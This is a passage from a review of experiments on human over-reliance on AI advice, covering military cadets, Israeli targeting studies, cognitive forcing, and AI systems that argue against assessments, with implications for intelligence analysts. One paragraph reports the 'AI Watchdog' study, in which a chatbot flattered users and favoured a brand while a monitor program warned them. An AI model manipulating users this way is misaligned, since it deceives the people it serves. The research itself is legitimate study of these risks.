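Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets better judges of advice, though they say they cannot prove it. The training was not randomly assigned, and the groups differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets but 43% of the public sample, which came from nine countries. Members of the public identified only 52% of the practice planes correctly, so many were probably guessing.

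The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task does not depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from tools released since 2022. If the public had been surveyed after three years of using chatbots, they might also have followed wrong advice less often because they had seen chatbots make mistakes, or more often because they had grown used to accepting AI advice.

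The adjusted analysis gives a further reason to doubt that education about AI explains the difference. If knowledge of AI protects people from wrong advice, participants who knew more should have followed it less often, but neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets might instead have paid closer attention because their course director had sent them the survey and they received a small amount of course credit for completing it.

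The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. The matched public sample hardly responded to the description. The tested advisers were no more accurate than the others in this experiment, but the cadets could not have known that. An agency might therefore help analysts by telling them how often a system has been right on similar questions, provided it has an honest figure.

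Asking officers whether they trust AI is a less reliable way to predict what they will do. Kahn and colleagues summarise two studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, which found that some US military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how the military should use and oversee it. One of the studies was a conjoint experiment, a survey in which researchers randomly vary the features of imaginary systems to see which ones affect people's answers. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI but followed wrong advice less often, and participants' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict their mistakes.

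### Decisions to open fire

In an experiment by Australian researchers, officer cadets seemed to ignore AI. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and decided each time whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

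Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly affected how often participants decided correctly. In one set of clips, whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera had a far larger effect.

Dobos and colleagues had told participants that the labels could be wrong, and they suggest that this warning may have led people to ignore them. That would be surprising, because warnings did not reduce anchoring in the experiments on considering the opposite. But every participant received the warning, so the experiment did not test its effect. The cadets could also see the rifle or camera for themselves, as an analyst can when she has the original satellite photograph. She has less reason to ignore an AI assessment based on many reports she has not read.

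The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. In the clearer version of one set of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but given the margin of error, the labels could have raised or lowered the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 1.5.

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), tested Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. In two experiments, 2,015 participants considered possible strikes based on information from either the AI system or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, people might defer to an AI system because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because nobody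 is clearly accountable for a machine's mistakes.

The participants preferred the human analysts. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers, and that the study found no evidence of automation bias.

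People who prefer human advice can still show automation bias. Suppose officers approve 70% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 60% of those that an AI system recommends, but only half of the recommendations from either source are sound. The officers would trust the AI less than the analysts, but still too much. To tell whether the Israeli participants were too cautious about the AI, one would need to know how accurate its recommendations were compared with those of the human analysts.

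The decision itself may also have encouraged caution. An officer who doubts a recommendation to attack can refuse it, and if many civilians might die, refusing is the safer mistake. An analyst who doubts an AI assessment still has to write a judgement, and errors in either direction may be equally bad. She may therefore be more willing to adopt the AI's answer than an officer is to approve a strike.

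The findings on explanations are the most relevant to intelligence analysis. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, participants in one of the two experiments also saw three items of source data for each scenario. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human recommendations. Explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract.

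People who evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully should accept sound ones more often and unsound ones less often. If explanations raised approval of both equally, they only made the AI more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. AI assessments usually come with several paragraphs of reasons, so analysts may not be as reluctant to follow them as the Israeli participants were to follow recommendations without explanations.

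Reports from the war in Gaza give a very different impression of how officers use such systems. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, cites investigative reports that human checks on targets lasted less than a minute. It suggests that this was due to a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept.

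If either explanation is right, people can approve a machine's recommendations without trusting it. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. If one officer had to check all fifty in an eight-hour day, she would have less than ten minutes for each, however sceptical she was. Participants in the Israeli experiments made individual choices and had no such quota. They also knew they were taking part in a study, and another reader on Schneier on Security wonders whether that changed their behaviour.

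An intelligence agency could create the same problem by expecting analysts to process more AI assessments than they have time to check. Adding a structured technique to each assessment would not help unless the agency also reduced the number of assessments or gave analysts more time.

### How far the results apply to intelligence analysis

Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they saw a reminder of their answer before making a final choice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people reason before they can accept advice. An analyst who opens an AI assessment before thinking about the question has no earlier answer to defend, so she may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

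The answers were also limited to "friendly" or "enemy", which hides anchoring. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a missile test at 20%, reads an AI assessment of 70% and moves to 45%. If the AI is wrong, its advice has made her estimate much less accurate. But an experiment that only recorded whether she thought a test was likely or unlikely would count her as having resisted the advice, because she would have answered "unlikely" both times.

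Kahn and colleagues also note that their experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as missing an attack that the AI system did not flag.

In the aircraft task, the AI's advice was a single sentence with no supporting argument. A written AI assessment gives an analyst more chances to spot a mistake, such as a misquoted report or an assumption she knows to be false. But because an AI can argue for a false claim as fluently as for a true one, a written assessment also gives her more reasons to believe a wrong conclusion.

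Participants in these experiments also used the systems only briefly. The aircraft task had ten rounds and the Australian task had twelve clips. An analyst might use the same AI system every day for a year, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that she would become less watchful if it were nearly always right. The AI in the aircraft task, however, was wrong half the time, so participants who were good at the task had little to gain from trusting it.

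Analysts usually have more time than participants in these experiments, who had seconds to look at a plane. An analyst with a day can read the original reports, ask a colleague or request another satellite image. The extra time should reduce over-reliance if she uses it to check the assessment, but she will do that only if she suspects a problem or follows a procedure that makes her look for one.

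A 2025 experiment by Nitzl and colleagues came closer to an analyst's daily work. Its 30 participants analysed 50 articles, some with an AI tool and some without. Those with the tool produced better assessments under time pressure, though they were no more confident in them. This is some evidence that AI can help with reading and summarising documents. But the experiment measured the tool's overall benefit, not participants' deference to it. To measure deference, the researchers would have needed to know where the tool was wrong and record whether participants noticed.

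These experiments count against the belief that military personnel accept whatever advice a machine gives them. The cadets usually resisted wrong advice on a task they could do, the Australian trainees seemed to ignore the AI, and the Israeli personnel preferred human analysts. The experiments are weaker evidence against the narrower concern that intelligence analysts defer too much to AI assessments, because analysts often face hard questions with detailed AI assessments in front of them. People in the aircraft experiment relied on advice more when the task was harder and when they were worse at it, and detailed information removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to use the AI.

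The results also suggest that a technique for challenging AI advice could cause more errors than it prevents. In the earlier example of an AI system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, analysts who switched to wrong advice as often as the cadets did would do so in fewer than two of the 20 cases where the system is wrong. A technique that prevented all of these errors would still reduce accuracy if it led analysts to reject two of the 80 correct assessments that they would otherwise have accepted. If analysts switched as often as the public did, there would be between three and four errors to prevent.

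The number could be much higher for analysts who read a long, well-argued assessment before they have formed a view. An agency could test this by recording analysts' probabilities before and after they read AI assessments, and comparing both with what later happened. It would need to ask some analysts for a probability only after they had read the assessment, because writing down an estimate first may make people less likely to defer.

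## Experiments that make people reason before accepting AI advice

In the aircraft experiments, everyone gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the results cannot show whether answering first made people defer less. Other researchers have compared people who had to think before accepting AI advice with people who could accept it immediately. The participants were mostly members of the public doing short online tasks, and nobody taught them an SAT. But many of the steps the participants followed resemble SATs, so these experiments are the closest thing to tests of SATs adapted for AI.

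| Step | Closest structured technique | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own answer before seeing the advice | Silent brainstorming | The competing idea comes from a machine, not a colleague |
| Say how the advice could go wrong | Premortem or "What if?" analysis | The mistake would be the machine's |
| List what the advice takes for granted | Key assumptions check | The assumptions are not the analyst's own |
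| Wait before seeing the advice | None | People get time but no instructions |
| Work through a checklist | A short version of almost any technique | The items stay the same whatever the question |

### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced it in *To Trust or to Think* as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

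Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people found the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
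|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that on those meals they found the ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group.

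The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and probably fewer than 50 people saw each one, so the experiment cannot show that recording an answer works better than waiting half a minute. There are other reasons to prefer recording an answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding on their own. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), a study of people who write with an AI's help, traces the practice of answering first to research on anchoring. A recorded answer also lets a reviewer see how much the advice changed the analyst's answer.

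Answering first may bias how an analyst judges the AI's advice. An analyst who has written down 20% for a missile test might, through confirmation bias, look harder for faults in an AI assessment of 70% than in one of 20%. The analyst might also treat an AI's 20% as independent confirmation when both estimates rest on the same reports. More generally, De Brito Duarte and Campos warn in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that cognitive forcing may reduce some biases and make others worse.

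The evidence on checklists is mixed and comes from medical studies that did not involve AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a mnemonic checklist helped medical students make better diagnostic decisions in written cases. In another study, training students in cognitive forcing did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

### Assumptions and "what if" questions

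Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment much closer to the work of an analyst who reads AI-written text. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants read an AI's plan and the draft it had written from that plan. The researchers planted a mistake in three of the five plans: one had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps. Participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether they had noticed the mistake or complained about a sound plan.

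Before giving feedback, one group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, as in a key assumptions check. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, much as in a "What if?" analysis. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and missed the fewest mistakes. It did significantly better than the "what if" group on both measures, but not significantly better than the control group. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone, which counts against adding steps in the hope that each will help. The groups reported similar mental effort.

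Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. Its results seem to contradict the simple comparison, and the most likely explanation is that it predicted mistakes rather than correct answers. As reported, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But the model also ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw figures, and it shows higher accuracy on the flawed plans, whereas the raw figures show lower accuracy. If it did predict mistakes, looking for assumptions may have roughly halved the odds of a mistake relative to the control group. However, the paper's own comparisons between groups do not show a clear advantage over the control group, so it is safer to conclude only that the assumptions exercise beat the "what if" exercise.

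One possible reason is that people can compare an assumption with the task in front of them. They can imagine a step failing without asking whether it was the right step, just as people in the premortem experiments often blamed an imagined failure on luck.

An analyst would find the assumptions exercise harder than these participants did, because the participants could choose from a list of possible assumptions or write their own. The same AI model produced both the plans and the lists, and a system that lists the assumptions behind its own assessment may leave out the one it got wrong. An analyst who knows the subject would therefore do better to write down her own assumptions before looking at the list.

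Neither experiment asked people directly why the AI might be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues write that Buçinca's experiment did, but its three designs varied only the timing of the advice.

### Warnings, written replies and biased advice

A more recent paper, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether having to write something helps people resist an AI. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a particular brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Some of those warned also had to write a reply to the warning before they could continue.

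Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. A warning alone reduced this to 53.7%. People who received the warning and also had to write a reply followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The groups of 30 were too small to establish that the written reply did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. The researchers suggest that writing may have distracted people from the message, though they did not measure attention.

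The warning had a large effect on some choices. Half of the people who received no warning chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who received only the warning. But the researchers looked only at manipulative recommendations, so a warning that made people suspicious of everything the chatbot told them would have looked just as successful.

This result is more encouraging than the earlier evidence that warnings do not reduce anchoring, perhaps because the program pointed to a particular message as people read it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with false statements by AI systems. It found that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising. *Warning people about the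 risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute) tested warnings about AI errors and biases in three medical experiments, and found that stressing the risk of error worked better than stressing accuracy.

An agency could apply this if its records show that a system often misses deception. It could tell analysts so, but only on assessments where deception matters, since frequent prompts may lose their effect. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to AI in decisions, mentions alert fatigue among doctors and findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias.

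Cognitive forcing failed most clearly in a 373-person trial of decisions about mental-health emergencies, *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026). According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI, and three forcing procedures failed to reduce the effect of the AI's bias on their decisions.

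*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an earlier experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same AI described the case with a flag instead of recommending an action.

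Cognitive forcing may work poorly against this kind of error because it makes people examine one case at a time. A recommendation to call the police can look reasonable in each case, and people can see that the AI treats some groups differently only by comparing many cases. An analyst would have the same difficulty with an AI system that always overrates the threat from one country. To detect the error, her agency would have to compare the system's past assessments of several countries with what happened.

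The finding about flags suggests another option. Instead of reporting that a missile test is likely, a system could report that fuel trucks have arrived and how often trucks have appeared before past tests. The analyst would then estimate the probability herself. She would still depend on the system to choose which facts to flag, so she could still miss facts it left out.

### People who enjoy effortful thought

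"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how willing a person is to do demanding mental work that nobody requires. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier research suggests that people with a high need for cognition make better decisions with AI and gain more from cognitive forcing. The trial on psychiatric patients is consistent with this, since forcing failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

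This idea rests mostly on Buçinca's experiment, where the evidence is less clear than its summary suggests. The researchers divided participants into two halves by their need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half, nearly the same gain. The gains differed more on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, where the share of right answers rose from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half. Only the high half's increase was statistically significant, but that alone does not show that forcing helped one half more than the other.

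Forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57% in the high half and from 50% to 37% in the low half. The low half followed wrong advice less often in both conditions, but mostly because they made more mistakes of their own.

Intelligence analysts chose a job that consists largely of effortful thought, so they may gain more from such procedures than the average online participant, but they may also like the procedures less. Participants in the high half trusted the AI less and were less keen to use the system when it had a forcing design, while those in the low half showed no such difference. The army officers who resisted ACH might have resisted these procedures too.

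An agency should be careful about relying on analysts' opinions of which procedure is useful. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca's participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants in Ghosh's experiment found the "what if" exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, although it led to worse feedback.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Many experiments have found that explaining an AI's advice does not reduce over-reliance, and some have found that explanations increase it. An explanation should help people notice bad reasoning and reject the answer, but people may take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining what it contains.

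In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to use the explanation, so they may solve the problem themselves or accept the answer without checking.

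The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in small and medium-sized ones, because following a coloured line was much easier than finding a way through a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Other studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more effort to follow than a coloured line. Over-reliance fell more when checking was easier, and it also fell when people could earn more money for correct answers.

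Two related experiments fit this account. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected short texts. Some saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with giving no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. When people can easily check a complete solution, hiding part of it removes useful information.

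A person can check the solution to a maze by following the line, but an analyst can't check that way whether a government will test a missile next month. She may have to wait months for the answer. In the meantime, she can check the material the assessment relies on: whether a report contains what the AI attributes to it, whether two reports come from the same informant, or whether a calculation is right.

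An AI assessment should therefore link each important claim to the passage that supports it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that citing sources is associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links are most useful when the file is large. An analyst can read three short reports in the time it takes to study the AI's explanation, but if the assessment rests on four hundred, links to the five that matter most could save her days.

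Easy checks can also reassure an analyst too much. In the maze, a wrong route always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake. An AI assessment, however, may quote six reports correctly and omit a seventh that contradicts them. The analyst could check every quotation and become more confident in a wrong conclusion. To find the missing report, she has to ask what evidence the files would contain if another hypothesis were true, then search for that evidence. This takes more effort than checking quotations, and the maze studies suggest that people often avoid such effort without a good reason to make it.

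The payment study suggests that incentives matter too. Checking takes an analyst effort now, but the benefit of being right may come long after she has changed jobs. If an agency recorded her probabilities and later scored them, she would have more reason to check.

### Breaking the advice into parts

SATs rely on the hope that people will find a weak step in an argument once they can see the steps. Seeing more of the AI's reasoning had a different effect in an experiment that Mishra, Holstein and colleagues reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026). In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They could see photographs and a description of each car, along with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time.

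One group saw only the AI's overall answer. A second also saw the AI's separate answers based on the photographs alone and on the written details alone. A third saw the overall answer with an explanation, and a fourth saw all three answers, each with an explanation.

| | Overall answer only | Separate answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
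| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw the separate answers and explanations made more correct decisions than people who saw only the overall answer, but mostly because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. They were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice about 1.6 times as often as right advice, compared with about 1.4 times for the other group. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, rejecting its advice improves accuracy only if this ratio exceeds 3, so both groups would have done better by accepting all of it.

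The table combines the effects of the separate answers and the explanations. Across all four groups, showing the separate answers raised the share who followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the share who overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations raised the share who followed right advice by a similar amount, but their effect on the share who overrode wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

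People relied on the advice more when they saw that the photographs and the written details led the AI to the same answer. When the two answers conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference to how much people relied on the advice. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the answers agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Participants had no obvious way to know this. Trusting two sources that agree is often sensible, but it is risky when both answers come from a single AI system, because they can share the same mistake.

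If a system finds no sign of an attack in either satellite images or intercepted messages, a single deception may explain both results. Showing an analyst the two results side by side does not alone prompt them to consider that possibility.

### When catching mistakes lowers accuracy

Several of these procedures made people reject wrong advice more often, but Buçinca's experiment suggests they can also make them reject correct advice more often. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right.

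Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Without any special procedure, analysts accept 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they choose the other one. They therefore get 85.5 cases right by accepting correct advice and 4 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 89.5.

Now suppose a forcing procedure cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and acceptance of right advice from 95% to 85%. The analysts get 76.5 correct answers by accepting right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 82.5. Accuracy has fallen by seven points even though over-reliance has fallen by a third.

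If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the procedure gains 0.20 × (1 − *p*) and loses 0.10 × *p*. The gain exceeds the loss only when *p* is below two-thirds. By the same reasoning, the forcing designs in the meal experiment would probably have reduced accuracy if the AI had been right in more than about 80% of the meals and people had otherwise behaved the same way.

An agency might accept lower accuracy if the procedure prevented a few disastrous mistakes. In the example, the procedure prevents 2 cases of over-reliance and adds 9 cases of under-reliance, so it would be worthwhile if a case of over-reliance did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a case of under-reliance. But in intelligence work, the harm depends mainly on what the analyst gets wrong, and she can miss an attack either by accepting the AI's wrong "no attack" assessment or by rejecting its correct "attack"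 assessment.

Suppose analysts consider 1,000 military build-ups, of which 100 lead to an attack. The AI correctly judges 90% of the build-ups that lead to an attack and 90% of those that don't, and analysts accept its advice at the rates given above. The table shows the expected number of mistakes if they use the procedure for all answers, for only one kind of answer, or not at all.

| Procedure used for | Missed attacks | False alarms | Correct answers |
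|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 10.5 | 94.5 | 895 |
| All answers | 17.5 | 157.5 | 825 |
| Only "no attack" | 8.5 | 175.5 | 816 |
| Only "attack" | 19.5 | 76.5 | 904 |

If analysts use the procedure for every answer, they miss more attacks than before, because they reject more of the AI's correct warnings. Using it only when the AI answers "attack" gives the most correct answers overall, because attacks are rare and only half of the AI's warnings are right, which is below the two-thirds threshold. But it also nearly doubles the number of missed attacks, so accuracy can be misleading when one mistake is much worse than another.

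To miss fewer attacks, analysts should use the procedure only when the AI answers "no attack". This catches 2 more attacks but causes 81 more false alarms, about 40 for each extra attack caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A government might pay for 40 more satellite passes to avoid a surprise attack, but it could not mobilise its army 40 times. Frequent false alarms could also lead officials to ignore the next warning.

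The numbers look better if an analyst who doubts the AI's answer can ask a colleague to review the case or request more information, and reverse the answer only if something new turns up. The 81 false alarms would then become 81 extra requests. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. For an intelligence agency, these might be cases where a missed attack would be disastrous, the AI detects no danger and there is still time to collect more evidence.

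## Tests of AI systems that apply the techniques or argue against an assessment

In the experiments so far, people challenged the assessments. An agency could have another AI system do this instead. The system could apply a structured technique, argue against an existing assessment, or lay out the evidence for each hypothesis and leave the conclusion to the analyst. Researchers have tested versions of all three designs, though rarely on intelligence questions.

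### AI systems that run the techniques

In the largest test, *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 language models on HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases drawn from research papers, company filings, and reports on computer failures and accidents. An AI system first removed the source's conclusions from each case. The models then had to propose explanations or predictions worth investigating and give support for each.

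Every model did this in two ways. In one, it answered directly. In the other, it could choose and run a sequence of techniques from a library of 12. The techniques were adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook and included ACH, structured brainstorming and chronologies. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings, much as chess players are rated from their wins and losses.

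The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without the techniques, to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. Kimi went from winning 12% of its comparisons to 21%, and Opus from 72% to 57%. The average change across all 15 models was almost exactly zero, but the effect differed clearly between fields.

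| Field | Models that improved, out of 15 | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | 12 | +38 |
| Financial analysis | 11 | +24 |
| Computer failures | 10 | +13 |
| Machine learning | 5 | −17 |
| Social science | 4 | −25 |
| Biomedicine | 2 | −34 |

The models submitted a single hypothesis in the three scientific fields but could submit any number in the other three. The second format suits techniques designed to widen the list of hypotheses. None of the six fields is intelligence, but explaining why an army is gathering at a border is more like investigating an accident than planning a biology experiment, so the results are mildly encouraging for intelligence work.

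These results do little to show whether the explanations were correct. In the accident cases, the AI judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations above those taken from the investigators' own reports, so its ratings probably reflected plausibility and breadth. Human experts made 1,500 comparisons and ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge, but the comparisons covered only finance, biomedicine and social science, and the published ranking does not separate work done with the techniques from work done without them. A check with a second AI judge covered only the direct answers. The measured effect of the techniques therefore depends on one AI model's judgments.

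Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some models found several plausible explanations while working through the techniques but left most of them out of the final answer. An analyst who uses such a system should ask for its working as well as its conclusion, because the hypothesis she needs may be one it left out.

An older study used material much closer to what analysts work with. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, gave language models three sets of practice reports from analyst training, each with a hidden plot and many irrelevant reports. The models mostly summarised the reports. Arranging the evidence in trees helped them sort relevant reports from irrelevant ones, but their reasoning stayed superficial. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result doesn't show what current systems can do. The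 practice reports would still make a good test of ACH. Each plot has a known solution, so researchers could compare how often current models find it with and without the technique.

### AI systems that argue against an assessment

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested AI-written objections with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

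Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore gave some participants one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, but only when their last trust rating was above 8. On problems where the participant and the AI had initially disagreed, these counter-explanations cut over-reliance at high-trust moments by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Over-reliance and under-reliance together fell by as much as 36%, so in at least one version of the experiment people must also have become less likely to reject correct advice.

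Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw them every time. When the AI overstated its confidence, high-trust participants who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine objections less closely when the objections always appear. If an agency attached an AI-written objection to every assessment, analysts might soon skip the objections.

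The interruption may account for part of the benefit, because a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. Each group had only 30 members of the public or 20 doctors, and most of the experiments used a simulated AI. A trial with a real language model had similar results, with over-reliance at moments of high trust falling from 56% to 42%.

It would be harder to pick the right moments in an intelligence agency. Participants learned immediately whether the AI had been right, but analysts often cannot. The researchers also tried to infer trust from earlier answers and results, but could not reliably identify when it was high. An agency could ask analysts how much they trust a system, but it would need the system's record to know whether that trust was excessive.

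*Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI that acted as devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. An "analyzer", which supported the decision without making a direct recommendation, reduced both errors when the AI performed badly. When the AI performed well, people rejected correct advice least often with the ordinary recommender. As with cognitive forcing, the best role for the AI depends on how accurate it is.

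Groups may tolerate a machine that objects to everything more easily than a colleague who has to do the same. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate in groups that were predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under some conditions, made better decisions.

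*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) placed a similar system in groups with senior and junior members. In interviews, some juniors said they felt less alone in disagreeing, while seniors found the system less useful over time. An analyst who doubts an AI assessment that her manager has already accepted might welcome such support. But the interviews recorded how people felt, and speaking up more often would not necessarily make a junior's judgments more accurate.

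Two AI systems can also argue against each other while a person judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after hearing a single AI consultant argue for one side. People who accepted the scientific consensus benefited most. An analyst with one confident AI assessment is in much the same position as those who heard only the consultant, so she might benefit from hearing the other side. But the claims in the study had known answers, which probably made the true side easier to defend. In a debate about whether a government will test a missile next month, both sides may have a reasonable case.

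The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its main finding, counts against saving analysts' time by having a cheaper model judge debates.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, argues that AI systems should stop giving people an answer to accept or reject. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person chooses a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may suggest hypotheses or help to rule out unlikely ones, but the person controls which to explore. An analyst could use it much as she uses ACH, with the system helping her research each hypothesis. Because the system would not give her an overall figure, she could not anchor on one.

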